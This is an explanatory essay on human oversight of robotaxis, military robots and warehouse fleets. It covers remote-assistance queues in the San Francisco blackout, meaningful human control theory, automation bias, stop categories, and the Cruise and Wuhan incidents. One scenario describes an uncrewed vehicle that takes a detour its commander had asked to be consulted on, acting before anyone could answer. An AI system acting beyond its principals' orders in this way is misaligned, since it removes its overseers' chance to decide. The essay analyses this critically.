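Robotaxi companies usually pool their staff, so any free assistant can take the next request. The average number of busy assistants is then the number of requests per minute multiplied by the minutes each request takes. The example below uses a fleet of 3,000 cars with 70 assistants on duty, roughly what Waymo reports. The request rates, the handling time and the number of cars caught in an outage are invented.

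If each car requests help once every two hours and each request takes one minute, the fleet's 3,000 cars make 1,500 requests an hour, or 25 a minute. On average, that keeps 25 of the 70 assistants on duty busy and leaves 45 free. By the fan-out formula, one assistant could look after 120 such cars, so 70 could in theory serve 8,400. A manager looking only at these averages might conclude that the company has hired too many assistants.

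Suppose a power cut darkens the traffic lights around 800 of the cars, and each of them starts sending ten requests an hour. That is 133 requests a minute. The 70 assistants can answer 70 a minute, so the backlog grows by 63 every minute, not counting requests from the other 2,200 cars. After five minutes, more than 300 requests are waiting.

The backlog eventually levels off because a car that is already waiting makes no new request. If each car drives for five minutes between requests, the queue settles at about 380 cars, each waiting for almost five and a half minutes. Including the 70 cars being helped, more than half of the cars in the affected area are then stationary at any moment. This calculation leaves out the effect of stationary cars on the others. A taxi that blocks a junction can cause the cars behind it to request help, which raises the rate of requests further.

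The average failed because it applies only when cars need help at different times. The power cut gave hundreds of cars the same problem at once. This was a correlated failure, even though every car was working as designed.

### The San Francisco blackout

Something similar happened to Waymo on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire blacked out about a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, taking turns with other drivers, and by the company's count they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Bloomberg Government's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reports that cars would occasionally "request a confirmation check" before going ahead, and that so many did this at once that the answers were delayed.

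*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials counted nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes in Waymo's data. The county transport authority, SFCTA, says more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled. The count of stoppages is more plausible, because one car can stop several times, and 1,500 separate cars would have been about half of Waymo's fleet, which serves six cities according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026).

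According to SFCTA, people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, and the city's emergency crews handled at least two of those retrievals. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services. Cars delayed one ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times.

Waymo's cars were not the only cause of the gridlock. The blackout also led the city's light rail and the regional trains to cut back their services, and police and fire crews directed vehicles at major junctions. But a police officer can immediately wave a human driver through a crossing, while a driverless car that has stopped to wait for an answer may stay where it is.

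Waymo eventually suspended the service. Gizmodo quotes the company as saying that it told its cars to pull over and park so that it could bring them back to its depots "in waves". In Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), Mayor Daniel Lurie said that he called Waymo's chief executive after hearing that taxis were blocking emergency vehicles. He said he asked for the cars to come off the road immediately, and the company complied. He also asked for a direct line to Waymo during such events. Tow-truck operators said they had spent hours removing cars before the service resumed on Sunday afternoon.

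Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed, and called the event an "operational management failure". That fits Waymo's explanation. A confirmation check is sensible for one car at a dark signal, but someone has to work out beforehand what will happen when hundreds of cars do the same.

The design of the cars also matters because it determines where they wait for help. Smith argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the definition of a minimal-risk condition, the state a car should reach when it cannot continue, needs a minimum standard. A slow reply from remote assistance is acceptable if the car keeps moving safely while it waits or first gets into an acceptable position, but not if it pauses in the middle of a crossing, however good the eventual answer is.

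Waymo promised to strengthen its software for power outages and to update the whole fleet. The city wanted a fuller explanation, and a committee of its Board of Supervisors questioned the company in public on 2 March 2026. Outsiders still cannot calculate how much of the jam the queue caused, because Waymo keeps the frequency of requests confidential.

### More staff, fewer requests or fewer cars

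The calculations below estimate what each remedy would require for the invented fleet, including the 2,200 cars outside the blackout, which add about 18 requests a minute. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which people performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70 per cent of the time, so a company should aim to keep its assistants below that.

| Situation | Requests per minute | Assistants on duty | Share of their time needed |
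|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary evening | 25 | 70 | 36% |
| Blackout, nothing changed | 152 | 70 | 217% |
| Blackout, extra staff | 152 | 217 | 70% |
| Blackout, affected cars make two requests an hour instead of ten | 45 | 70 | 64% |
| Blackout, fleet one-third the size | 51 | 70 | 72% |
| Blackout, affected cars parked | 18 | 70 | 26% |

The city in this example would need almost 150 surge staff, all trained and able to start within minutes. On an ordinary evening they would have nothing to do. Cities could share a reserve, since two blackouts seldom coincide, but a faulty software update could affect every city at once. Extra staff are most useful for small surges and for unforeseen problems that still need human judgement.

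The same staff can supervise more cars if each car sends fewer requests, and Waymo's promised update appears to take this approach. The risk is that a car will sometimes go when an assistant would have told it to wait. Before removing the assistant's check, a company should therefore look at how often assistants disagreed with what the car was about to do. If they almost never disagreed, the check added delay but little safety.

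A supervisor could also answer many cars at once, much as the OFFSET commander gave one order to a group. Someone who has confirmed that the traffic signals are out across a district could tell every car there to treat them as four-way stops. This would replace hundreds of separate requests, but a mistake would affect hundreds of cars. The cars would still have to check for pedestrians and cross traffic themselves.

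Some requests should be answered before others. A car blocking a fire engine matters more than one at the kerb, but a queue that runs in order of arrival ignores this. Olsen and Goodrich discuss software that directs a person to the robot with the greatest need, but they note that a poor measure of need can do worse than taking turns. In their example, the software keeps directing the person to a robot with a bad wheel when it would be best to abandon that robot. For taxis, the measure would need to include what the car is obstructing, which the car may not detect. Calls from emergency dispatchers could supply some of that information if the company connected them to the queue.

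Smaller fleets are the most dependable remedy because they do not require anyone to predict the cause of the next surge. But they are expensive, since in this example a company would give up two-thirds of its cars every day to prepare for a rare surge. A temporary limit costs less. Zoox already says that it may take taxis out of service when its staff have too much to do. A company could apply the same rule by district, parking some cars and refusing new trips as soon as requests to staff begin to rise. It would have to act early, while the cars can still reach a parking place, so it would sometimes strand customers over a power cut that ends ten minutes later.

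## When does a person's role amount to control?

Hiring enough remote staff ensures that somebody responds when a robot sends a request for help, but not that the response changes what the robot does. A supervisor can have a screen, a stop button and the formal right to reject a plan, and still have no effect on the robots' behaviour. Most attempts to define what more is needed come from the debate about autonomous weapons, where the usual term is "meaningful human control".

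### The origin of the phrase

Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons, brought the phrase into that debate in 2013. It held that humans, not computers, should ultimately control decisions about lethal force and so remain morally responsible for them. Armed forces could already point to an operator "in the kill chain", but critics thought this requirement was too weak. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* gives the reasons. The operator has limited information and little time, and the way a display presents that information can bias the decision. People also tend to accept whatever an automated system offers.

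The principle won wide support before anyone had worked out what it meant in practice. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to supply the missing theory in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They start with ways a person can be present without being in control. A person may be able to influence one part of a process but not the part that matters most, or may press a button by reflex when a light comes on. Another may have plenty of influence but misunderstand what the machine can do. Criminal law usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity, so it may be unfair and difficult to convict someone whose only link to a harm was pressing the button.

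Their theory adapts an account of ordinary human action. In 1998 the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argued that people can be responsible for their acts, even if those acts have causes, as long as they have "guidance control" over them. Guidance control requires two things. First, the process that leads to the act must respond to reasons, meaning that in a sufficiently broad range of circumstances, a strong reason to act differently would have led to a different act. A man with a severe fear of open spaces may see someone collapse in the street and know that he should help, but be unable to leave the house, so his behaviour doesn't respond to a reason he accepts. Second, the process must be the person's own. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin must answer for the result because they chose to rely on chance. A victim of brainwashing doesn't meet this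 condition, because they didn't choose the process behind their acts.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a robot and its software as part of the process through which people act. They therefore apply Fischer and Ravizza's two requirements to the whole system, including its staff and procedures.

### Tracking and tracing

The tracking condition requires that the system's decisions be "responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances", and that people be able to demonstrate and verify this. The condition applies no matter how many devices and layers of software lie between a person and the final effect.

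The term "tracking" comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. A thermometer tracks the temperature because the mercury would stand lower if the room were colder. A weapon's sensors track whether children are at a target only if they would report children when some were there and none when there were none. A system can give correct results without tracking the facts. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by detecting snow, because most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow. It gave good results, but it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. A system under meaningful human control has to track both the facts and the purposes of the people responsible for it, so that its behaviour changes when either changes.

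The people whose reasons a robot tracks need not include the person at the screen. A self-driving taxi that stays within the speed limit against its passenger's wishes can still track the reasons of the legislators who set the limit.

The tracing condition requires at least one person who helps to design, program, operate or deploy the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects its use may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects because of their role. We judge drunk drivers similarly. They may be unable to prevent a crash when it happens, but they are responsible because they chose earlier to drink and drive.

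If $U(x)$ means that person $x$ understands the machine and $R(x)$ means that $x$ understands their own responsibility for it, tracing requires

$$\exists x\,\bigl(U(x) \land R(x)\bigr)$$

This is stronger than

$$\exists x\,U(x) \land \exists y\,R(y)$$

because the second formula allows two people to have half of the understanding each. For example, a weapon's programmers may know its limits well but assume that its use is the commanders' business. The commanders may accept that its use is their business but overestimate the weapon because they have had too little training. Nobody intends any misuse, yet no one meets the tracing condition, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven see a responsibility gap here.

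The two conditions do not require someone to watch the machine at the moment it acts. The robot ethicist Peter Asaro and others hold that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens, while Roorda argues that following NATO's targeting procedures beforehand can be enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that a person can have control from a distance and ahead of time, but they doubt that procedures alone give commanders the understanding they need. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war-crimes prosecutor, who lists what a general would have to consider before launching an autonomous weapon, including its accuracy, its ability to comply with the law in that place, whether staff could switch it off immediately, and whether the enemy could take over its software.

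A person can have meaningful control over an act that is wrong. A commander might knowingly use a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war and get the unlawful attack she wanted. She is clearly to blame because she had meaningful control over the attack.

### What engineers would have to build

*Meaningful human control*, by Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, turns the two conditions into properties a system can have. The system should have explicit technical and moral boundaries, which cover what it can do and what it ought to do. For warehouse carts, the technical boundary would include the slope of the floor, and the moral boundary would include a rule against blocking fire exits. People and software should also have compatible representations of the task and of each other's limits. A car is in danger, for example, if the driver believes the software is in control but the software's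 settings assign control to the driver.

The third property is the rule of proportion between ability, authority and responsibility. The fourth links what the machine does to human decisions in both directions. People who make a decision with moral consequences should know at the time that they are responsible for it, even if a machine will carry it out. An investigator should be able to trace any outcome back to the decisions that led to it, so people have to record them. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that these links may demand more than the original tracing condition.

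Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, points out that the theory's tracing condition requires someone to understand the system, but does not specify whether that person must know its inner logic or only how it usually behaves. The condition is intentionally vague so that designers can adapt it to different uses, but this also makes it easy for a company to claim that it has met the condition.

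The other problem affects tracking, because reasons do not always favour one action over another. One route to a hospital may be quicker for the patient and another safer for the crew, with neither reason clearly outweighing the other. Software that takes account of every relevant reason may still have to choose between the routes. If it chooses without telling anyone, it settles a question that people's reasons left open.

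### Orders given beforehand, or control spread over an institution

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) find meaningful human control too restrictive for armed forces. Their alternative, *Meaningful human command*, takes its name from Devitt's 2023 paper on directives written before the machines set out. Devitt modelled these on advance directives, in which patients state what treatment they would want if they could no longer speak for themselves. Hepworth and colleagues instead build on mission command, the military practice in which a commander states the purpose, desired outcome and limits, and subordinates decide how to proceed. They object to constant supervision because an enemy can jam the link it depends on, and because waiting for a human loses the machine's speed advantage.

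This disagreement is partly about definitions. Hepworth and colleagues define meaningful human control as direct oversight by someone who can intervene, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not require such oversight. Good orders could be one way to satisfy their tracking condition. The two groups differ more on tracing. Hepworth and colleagues argue that a chain of human decisions always leads to the use of a weapon, so there is always a chain of responsibility too. But the programmers and commanders in the earlier example also formed a chain of decisions, and none of them both understood the weapon and felt responsible for it. Testing, certification and joint training, on which Hepworth and colleagues also rely, would do more to close that gap than the chain itself.

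Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, spreads control across an organisation. His report reviews the literature on people who work with drone swarms in disasters and includes no new experiment. He still requires both tracking and tracing, but lets the understanding come from a responsible "human or institution". Interface engineers are responsible for showing uncertainty accurately, operators for deciding when to intervene, commanders for the mission's aims and risks, and management for training and review. Longo also wants people to be able to contest what a system does. Operators should be able to challenge unreliable inputs, and casualties should be able to challenge how a swarm has ranked them.

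This describes large organisations realistically, since no one in them knows everything. But adding "or institution" weakens the tracing condition, because an institution may own a complete set of manuals that none of its employees has read in full.

### Three cases

Suppose a supervisor approves every plan for a fleet within two seconds. The real time may be even shorter, since fifty assignments a minute would leave only 1.2 seconds for each. The tracking condition suggests asking whether the supervisor would have rejected a bad plan. Someone who would also have approved a route through a crowd of visitors is not responding to the content of the plans. The fleet may still be under meaningful human control if its engineers built good limits into the planner, but then the control comes from the engineers and the approvals add nothing.

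Giving the supervisor formal responsibility doesn't help either. Kozlovski discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in 2018. He argues that simply making the safety driver formally responsible would not satisfy tracing, because the driver also needs suitable training and a practical way to act. Longo cites similar requirements for effective oversight: the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, self-control and fitting intentions. The two-second supervisor has the power to refuse but hardly any of the information. Longo writes that such jobs can arise when a principle of human oversight becomes a company procedure, and the procedure becomes a prompt that someone has to confirm.

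Advocates of command would remove the approval prompt and write better limits for the robots. This seems right for routine trips between marked bays, since a quick approval mainly gives a false impression of who is in control. But a plan that could injure someone should go to a supervisor who has time to read it.

The second case is a commander who sets strict limits and then loses contact. In a fictional story by Hepworth and colleagues, an uncrewed ground vehicle carries an unconscious soldier to a field hospital. It offers three routes, and the commander chooses one that is partly hidden from the enemy. The commander also orders the vehicle to report with a recommendation if a deviation would add more than 5 per cent to the journey time. A fallen tree then blocks the track, and the only workable detour adds 7 per cent. The vehicle sends a message, detects that the message was not delivered,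 and takes the detour anyway. The commander hears of the detour while it is under way and approves it.

If control means supervision, it ended when the link failed. Under the tracking condition, control could have continued, because the vehicle still acted for the commander's purpose of saving the soldier without exposing him. Hepworth and colleagues treat the detour as the kind of initiative a commander would want from a human subordinate. But the commander had asked to be told about such a deviation, and the vehicle acted before anyone could answer, so any approval could only endorse the decision after the fact.

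The flaw is in the order, which did not say what to do if nobody replied. Warehouse carts that follow the VDA 5050 standard treat an unanswered request as refused. A cart can wait safely, but a patient who needs surgery may not be able to. A commander who expects to lose contact therefore has to decide in advance how the vehicle should treat each kind of request if it goes unanswered. Even then, the vehicle can respond only to reasons the commander had when the link failed. If the hospital moves or the two sides agree to a ceasefire, the commander's reasons change, but the vehicle keeps following the old ones. An expiry time on the orders would limit the damage.

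The third case is the hardest for all these accounts. Three warehouse supervisors each approve an order from the same planner. One order closes the north aisle for cleaning, another redirects its traffic through the south corridor, and the last lets carts waiting for a charger park along the corridor wall. Each order is sensible on its own, but together they block a fire exit.

The system has failed to track a reason that everyone in the building shares. Tracing may also fail if the engineers knew that orders could combine badly but assumed the supervisors would watch the exits. Good records would lead an investigator to all three approvals, none of which was a decision to block an exit. A commander could have written "keep the exits clear" into the orders, but this helps only if a person or program checks the combined plan against that instruction. Hepworth and colleagues also envisage machines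 that divide up a mission and delegate the parts to other machines, which would produce more orders that no person has read.

Longo's approach is the most useful here. He draws on research into military targeting, where no single person has full control at any point, and concludes that organisations should make the division of responsibility explicit. A warehouse company could give one person the job of reviewing the combined plan, or have a program test it before release. Otherwise nobody controls the outcome, because each supervisor controls only one part of the plan. A checker like Liu and colleagues', which examines steps one at a time, would miss the blocked exit unless engineers had written a rule about the whole floor.

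### How often people catch a machine's mistakes

All these proposals rely at some point on a person noticing that the software is wrong. How much this achieves depends on three quantities. Let $e$ be the share of the machine's proposals that are wrong, $c$ the share of those errors that a person catches, and $s$ the share of good proposals that the person turns into mistakes. After the check, the share that is wrong is

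$$e(1-c) + (1-e)\,s$$

Suppose 1 per cent of the software's proposals are wrong, and a supervisor catches half of the errors but spoils 1 per cent of the good proposals. The final error rate is then about 1.5 per cent, which is higher than it would be without the supervisor. If the supervisor spoils only 0.1 per cent of the good proposals, the rate falls to about 0.6 per cent. These figures are invented, but they illustrate a general pattern. As software improves, fewer errors are left to catch, and the supervisor's own mistakes matter more.

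Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, lowers $c$. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured it in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), using a simulated flight task. Some volunteers had a very reliable but imperfect computer aid. When the aid failed to report an event, they responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for volunteers who watched the instruments without an aid. Volunteers with the aid also followed wrong recommendations that contradicted their training and other, fully reliable instruments.

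People can also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice because it comes from a machine. Researchers call this algorithm aversion, and it raises $s$. A supervisor who has learned to distrust a fleet's planner may be no safer than one who trusts it completely. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) studies human and AI-based decisions about national security in nine countries, and *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares both tendencies in the United States Military Academy and the general public.

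Two accidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq show that people can die when a check fails. On 23 March, a US Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

In 2004, the British Ministry of Defence published a summary of its inquiry into the Tornado's loss. The Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, because its flight path matched the broad criteria in the software. The equipment that identified the Tornado as friendly had probably failed. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had not focused on recognising false alarms. The battery also lacked communications equipment that would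 have given the crew a fuller picture of the aircraft around them.

The crew made the final decision and had the authority to hold fire, so a person was formally in control. But the computer had detected a feature that often accompanies a threat rather than the threat itself, just as the classifier had detected snow. The crew had little time, information or training to notice the difference, so it would be hard to call their control meaningful.

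A human check can also introduce a mistake. In one case, a Waymo remote assistant wrongly cleared a car to pass a stopped school bus. The law requires drivers to stop for such a bus because children may be crossing the road. That was the relevant reason, but the car responded to the assistant's answer instead. By the tracking condition, the car would have been under better human control if it had refused, even though it would have disregarded the assistant.

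The car's check of a suggested path is not a safeguard here, because the road beside a school bus can be clear when the car checks it and still be illegal to use. One remedy would be to let a single assistant make the car only more cautious at a school bus, and to require a second person's agreement before the car passes it. This would leave some cars stuck behind broken-down buses, which seems acceptable.

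### Training, time and better displays

Defenders of human oversight can reply that these failures come from bad working conditions, which employers can improve. The evidence supports them in part.

In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier, Burdick and Rosenblatt found that training participants to recognise automation bias led them to follow fewer wrong recommendations, but they missed just as many events that the aid had failed to report. Crews of two did no better than people working alone. Training may help a supervisor to question a strange route on the screen, but it does much less to help them notice a robot that is in trouble and has sent no message. Cummings and Mitchell found a similar weakness in their drone experiment, where unnoticed problems caused the longest waits.

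Telling people that they will have to answer for their decisions also seems to help. In another experiment from 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found less automation bias among participants who were held accountable for their accuracy or their overall performance. This gives the tracing condition some practical support, since people who know they are responsible appear to check better. But accountability can help only if the person has the means to check, and it would not give a supervisor with two seconds per plan any more information.

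If the crew had waited longer before firing, they might have spared the Tornado. The Ministry of Defence says the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But if the threat had been real, waiting could have killed the crew. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warn that the military advantage of speed may influence how much human judgement armed forces consider acceptable. Civilian fleets have an easier choice, because a cart can usually stand still for half a minute while somebody reads its plan, and the main consequence is a late delivery.

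Better displays can give supervisors evidence to check. Longo describes a test in which drones estimated people's heart rates with an overall error of 14.3 beats per minute and failed altogether in a third of the recordings. Movement, blood, dirt and skin tone all affected the readings. If the software reduces such data to one triage category with a confidence score, the supervisor cannot tell a good reading from a guess. A display could mark the failed readings and show where the sensors disagree.

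The division of work between person and software also matters. Longo reports triage experiments in which people stayed more engaged and complied better with ethical requirements when the software advised them or did tasks they had delegated than when it did the triage autonomously. Most research on remote triage uses healthy volunteers, scripted behaviour or small samples, so it is uncertain how well the results would apply in a real disaster. Interpreting extra information can also add to a supervisor's overload. An on-screen explanation achieves little if the person reading it cannot correct the decision.

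An employer can test whether these measures work. Liu and colleagues tested their checker by planting faults in simulated missions, and a company could test its supervisors the same way by occasionally adding a bad plan to the queue while software prevents any robot from carrying it out. The share of these planted plans that supervisors reject is an estimate of $c$. It should come from ordinary shifts, because people who know they are being tested are likely to read more carefully. If supervisors catch few of the planted faults, the company can slow the queue, send them only the plans that could hurt someone, or stop counting their approval as a safeguard.

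## What happens when someone tries to stop a robot or a fleet?

A supervisor who spots a bad plan still has to stop the robot from carrying it out. This override takes seven steps. A person has to notice the problem, understand it, decide what to do and send an instruction. The robot then has to receive the instruction, act on it and reach a safe state. It usually keeps moving in the meantime, so it travels farther with every delay.

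Suppose a remote supervisor is watching a driverless taxi travelling at 13 metres a second, or about 47 kilometres an hour. A cable has fallen across the road, and the car's sensors have missed it. The supervisor needs five seconds to notice the cable, understand the danger, decide and press stop. The signal takes a quarter of a second to reach the car, which then brakes at 6 metres per second squared. If $v$ is the speed, $t_p$ the person's time, $t_n$ the network delay and $a$ the braking rate, the car comes to rest after

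$$d = v\,t_p + v\,t_n + \frac{v^2}{2a} \approx 65 + 3 + 14 = 82 \text{ metres}$$

Most of that distance comes from the supervisor's reaction time. Eliminating network delay would save 3 metres, whereas reacting one second faster would save 13.

The five-second figure also depends on the supervisor already looking at the right car. In Cummings and Mitchell's drone experiment, unnoticed problems led to waits averaging more than four minutes, long enough for the taxi to travel over three kilometres.

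Engineers can save time by automating the early steps. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a work cell at Siemens in which a humanoid robot picks up small cubes. A light curtain, a row of invisible beams, covers the open side. Anyone who walks through the beams triggers a stop, so nobody has to notice the person or decide to stop the robot. If a person walks at 1.6 metres a second and the robot needs one second to stop, the curtain has to be at least 1.6 metres from the robot. That would be hard in this cell, which measures 3 metres by 1.5.

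The cell also has an emergency button, but Ding and colleagues treat it only as a supplementary measure, as the standard for emergency stops requires. A button helps only if someone sees the danger and presses it in time.

### Why stopping can be unsafe

Machinery standards sort stops into three categories, according to what happens to the power. Universal Robots, which makes robot arms, uses them as follows.

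| Stop category | Power to the motors | Use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cut immediately | A fault, or a breach of a safety limit |
| 1 | Kept on until the arm has stopped, then cut | Emergency stop |
| 2 | Kept on, so that the arm holds its position | Protective stop |

Universal Robots' *Glossary* describes a category 0 stop as uncontrolled. Each joint brakes as fast as it can, so the arm may leave its programmed path and hit something the path would have avoided. In a category 1 stop, the arm stays on its path, which is safer if the control system still works.

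Cutting the power is a good way to stop a machine that comes to rest without it, but a robot holding a load will drop it if the gripper needs power to stay closed. The arm can also fall. OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a manual from the US workplace safety regulator, warns that a hydraulic arm can drop on a worker if a burst line loses pressure.

A drone needs power to stay in the air. If someone cut the motors of a drone flying at 13 metres a second and a height of 50 metres, it would land about three seconds later and 41 metres ahead, ignoring air resistance. Hovering or making a controlled landing would usually be safer, but both need working motors and sensors.

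A humanoid robot has the same difficulty on the ground, because it has to keep balancing to stand still. When Ding and colleagues' robot receives a stop command, it comes to a balanced standstill with its power on. This stop is hard to certify because it depends on the software that keeps the robot upright. In a Siemens example for conventional machinery, the emergency button, its wiring and the safety controller together have about 5.9 dangerous failures per billion hours, or one in roughly 19,000 years of continuous operation. Ding and colleagues have no such figure for the balancing software, so they do not claim that the whole stop is certifiable.

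Sometimes a humanoid is moving too fast to stop upright. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) argues that forcing it to try can be worse than a controlled fall. When the stop command arrives, the method estimates whether the robot can still stop upright and chooses a stop or a controlled fall accordingly. In simulation, stops succeeded from 96.4 per cent of 179,650 starting states. The remaining failures, about 6,500, are a lot for an emergency stop, although many of the starting states may be rare in ordinary work.

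### The Cruise crash of October 2023

A robotaxi can stop in a dangerous place. A minimal-risk manoeuvre, such as pulling over, is meant to reduce this danger without human help. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the term is too strong. The industry's definition of the resulting condition requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, even if the remaining risk isn't minimal.

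On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a traffic light in San Francisco. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. A woman was crossing ahead of them against the signal. The Nissan hit her, and she ended up in the taxi's path. The Nissan's driver fled. Koopman reconstructs the next few seconds from two investigations that Cruise commissioned.

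| Seconds from the taxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −0.78 | The woman enters the taxi's lane. Immediate braking could still prevent a collision. |
| 0 | The taxi hits her at about 30 kilometres an hour, and a front wheel then runs over her. |
| 1.78 | The taxi comes to a stop. |
| 1.83 | The taxi starts to pull over, with the woman trapped underneath. |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect and see that the taxi is already pulling over. |
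| 5.8 | The software responds to a slipping wheel by slowing the taxi gradually. |
| 8.8 | The taxi comes to rest. |

The taxi dragged the woman about six metres, at up to 12 kilometres an hour. She survived with severe injuries. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, the engineering firm Exponent traced the second movement to errors about where the woman was, which part of the car had hit her and where the car was. The software had classified the crash as a side impact, for which its programmed response was to leave the lane. Exponent identified no hardware or software failure; the manoeuvre worked as designed but relied on incorrect information about the crash.

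Remote staff had a twentieth of a second to intervene between the car's stop and its new movement. The car had requested their guidance, and they connected quickly by human standards, but it moved again without waiting for an answer. Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, suggests that Cruise may have programmed the immediate pull-over because the city had criticised its cars for blocking lanes. The investigators' published report gives no reason other than reaching a minimal-risk condition.

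Koopman argues that the car should have waited for remote confirmation after a crash with a pedestrian. Waiting would block a lane while somebody looked at the video, sometimes because of a false alarm. That seems a small inconvenience when someone may be under the car.

The dragging ended when a much simpler check detected a spinning wheel. The woman's body had obstructed the car and caused the wheel to spin, but the software did not recognise her. Otherwise, the manoeuvre might have continued for up to 30 metres. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. According to Cruise, the state's reasons included the company's failure to disclose the dragging in a meeting the morning after it happened.

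### The Wuhan stoppage of March 2026

In Wuhan, the danger came from cars that stopped and stayed where they were. The traffic police began receiving calls about stationary Apollo Go taxis at around 8:57 p.m. on 31 March (Zhang, 2026, *Apollo Go autonomous vehicles stall in Wuhan, causing traffic disruption*). Police, transport officials and company staff went out to deal with the cars. The Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026) reports a preliminary police count of more than 100 cars and calls the outage the first reported mass shutdown of robotaxis in China. Singh, in *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch*, puts the Wuhan fleet at more than 1,000, which would mean about a tenth of it stopped, but the Los Angeles Times puts the fleet only in the hundreds.

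The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026) emphasises that the cars did not pull over. Some stood in the middle lanes of elevated ring roads while traffic passed on both sides. Police reported no injuries. Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) mentions minor collisions, and Semafor's *Major outage hits Chinese robotaxis firm* (2026) relays a report of at least three accidents.

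Passengers' experiences of asking for help varied widely. The Chinese financial news site FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) cites a passenger whose car displayed a message that staff should arrive in about five minutes. After ten minutes, the passenger pressed the SOS button. Someone answered within seconds, blamed a network fault and offered a refund, and the passenger got out through a door that opened normally.

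Another passenger, Lu Guanggu, was stranded on the Third Ring Road with lorries speeding past. *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers* (City News Service) reports that he called the SOS system useless and that his video shows calls from the rear screen hanging up automatically. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) adds that the app still showed his trip as active. After about half an hour, an automated voice in the car blamed a "network issue". The car left the main carriageway only after the SOS system responded, and the journey, normally about 20 minutes, took nearly two hours.

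The cause remains uncertain. The police blamed a "system failure" without elaborating. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University whom Wang quotes, thought the cars had more likely lost communication with the company's servers than had a fault in their driving software. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), an article on a Chinese news portal, states as fact that the cars lost their link to the cloud and that this triggered a minimal-risk stop, but Baidu has not confirmed it. In July, The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026) reported that neither the company nor the government had disclosed the cause. There was still no explanation in September, according to FintecDaily's article.

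What the cars could have done depends on the cause. If they lost only their link, their own driving systems could have taken them to the roadside, as Zhu thinks should happen. If the driving software had failed, stopping in the lane may have been the best option left. Lu's car eventually drove off the carriageway, which fits either a lost link or a software fault that somebody had since repaired.

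Lu noticed the problem at once and knew what he wanted the car to do, but his override failed when he tried to send it. Either the emergency calls depended on whatever had broken, or a hundred stranded cars produced more calls than the staff could answer, as happened with requests for help in the San Francisco blackout. An emergency line that fails along with the cars is useless when people most need it.

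Baidu's customer service confirmed on 1 April that the company had suspended its service across Wuhan. The authorities then stopped issuing new permits for driverless vehicles nationwide, according to unnamed people cited in The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*. Companies could not add cars to their fleets, start new tests or expand to another city. The government completed an industry-wide review in late June, and the authorities had begun issuing permits again by 23 July.

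On 3 August, 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) reported that people could order Apollo Go taxis again in three Wuhan districts. FintecDaily reported that some passengers completed trips in one district, while others in another district waited a long time and no car accepted their order. It also reported that Baidu changed its terms of service on 18 August, so that passengers who order a taxi now accept network failures, lost communication and power cuts as known risks.

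### Who can stop a robot besides its company?

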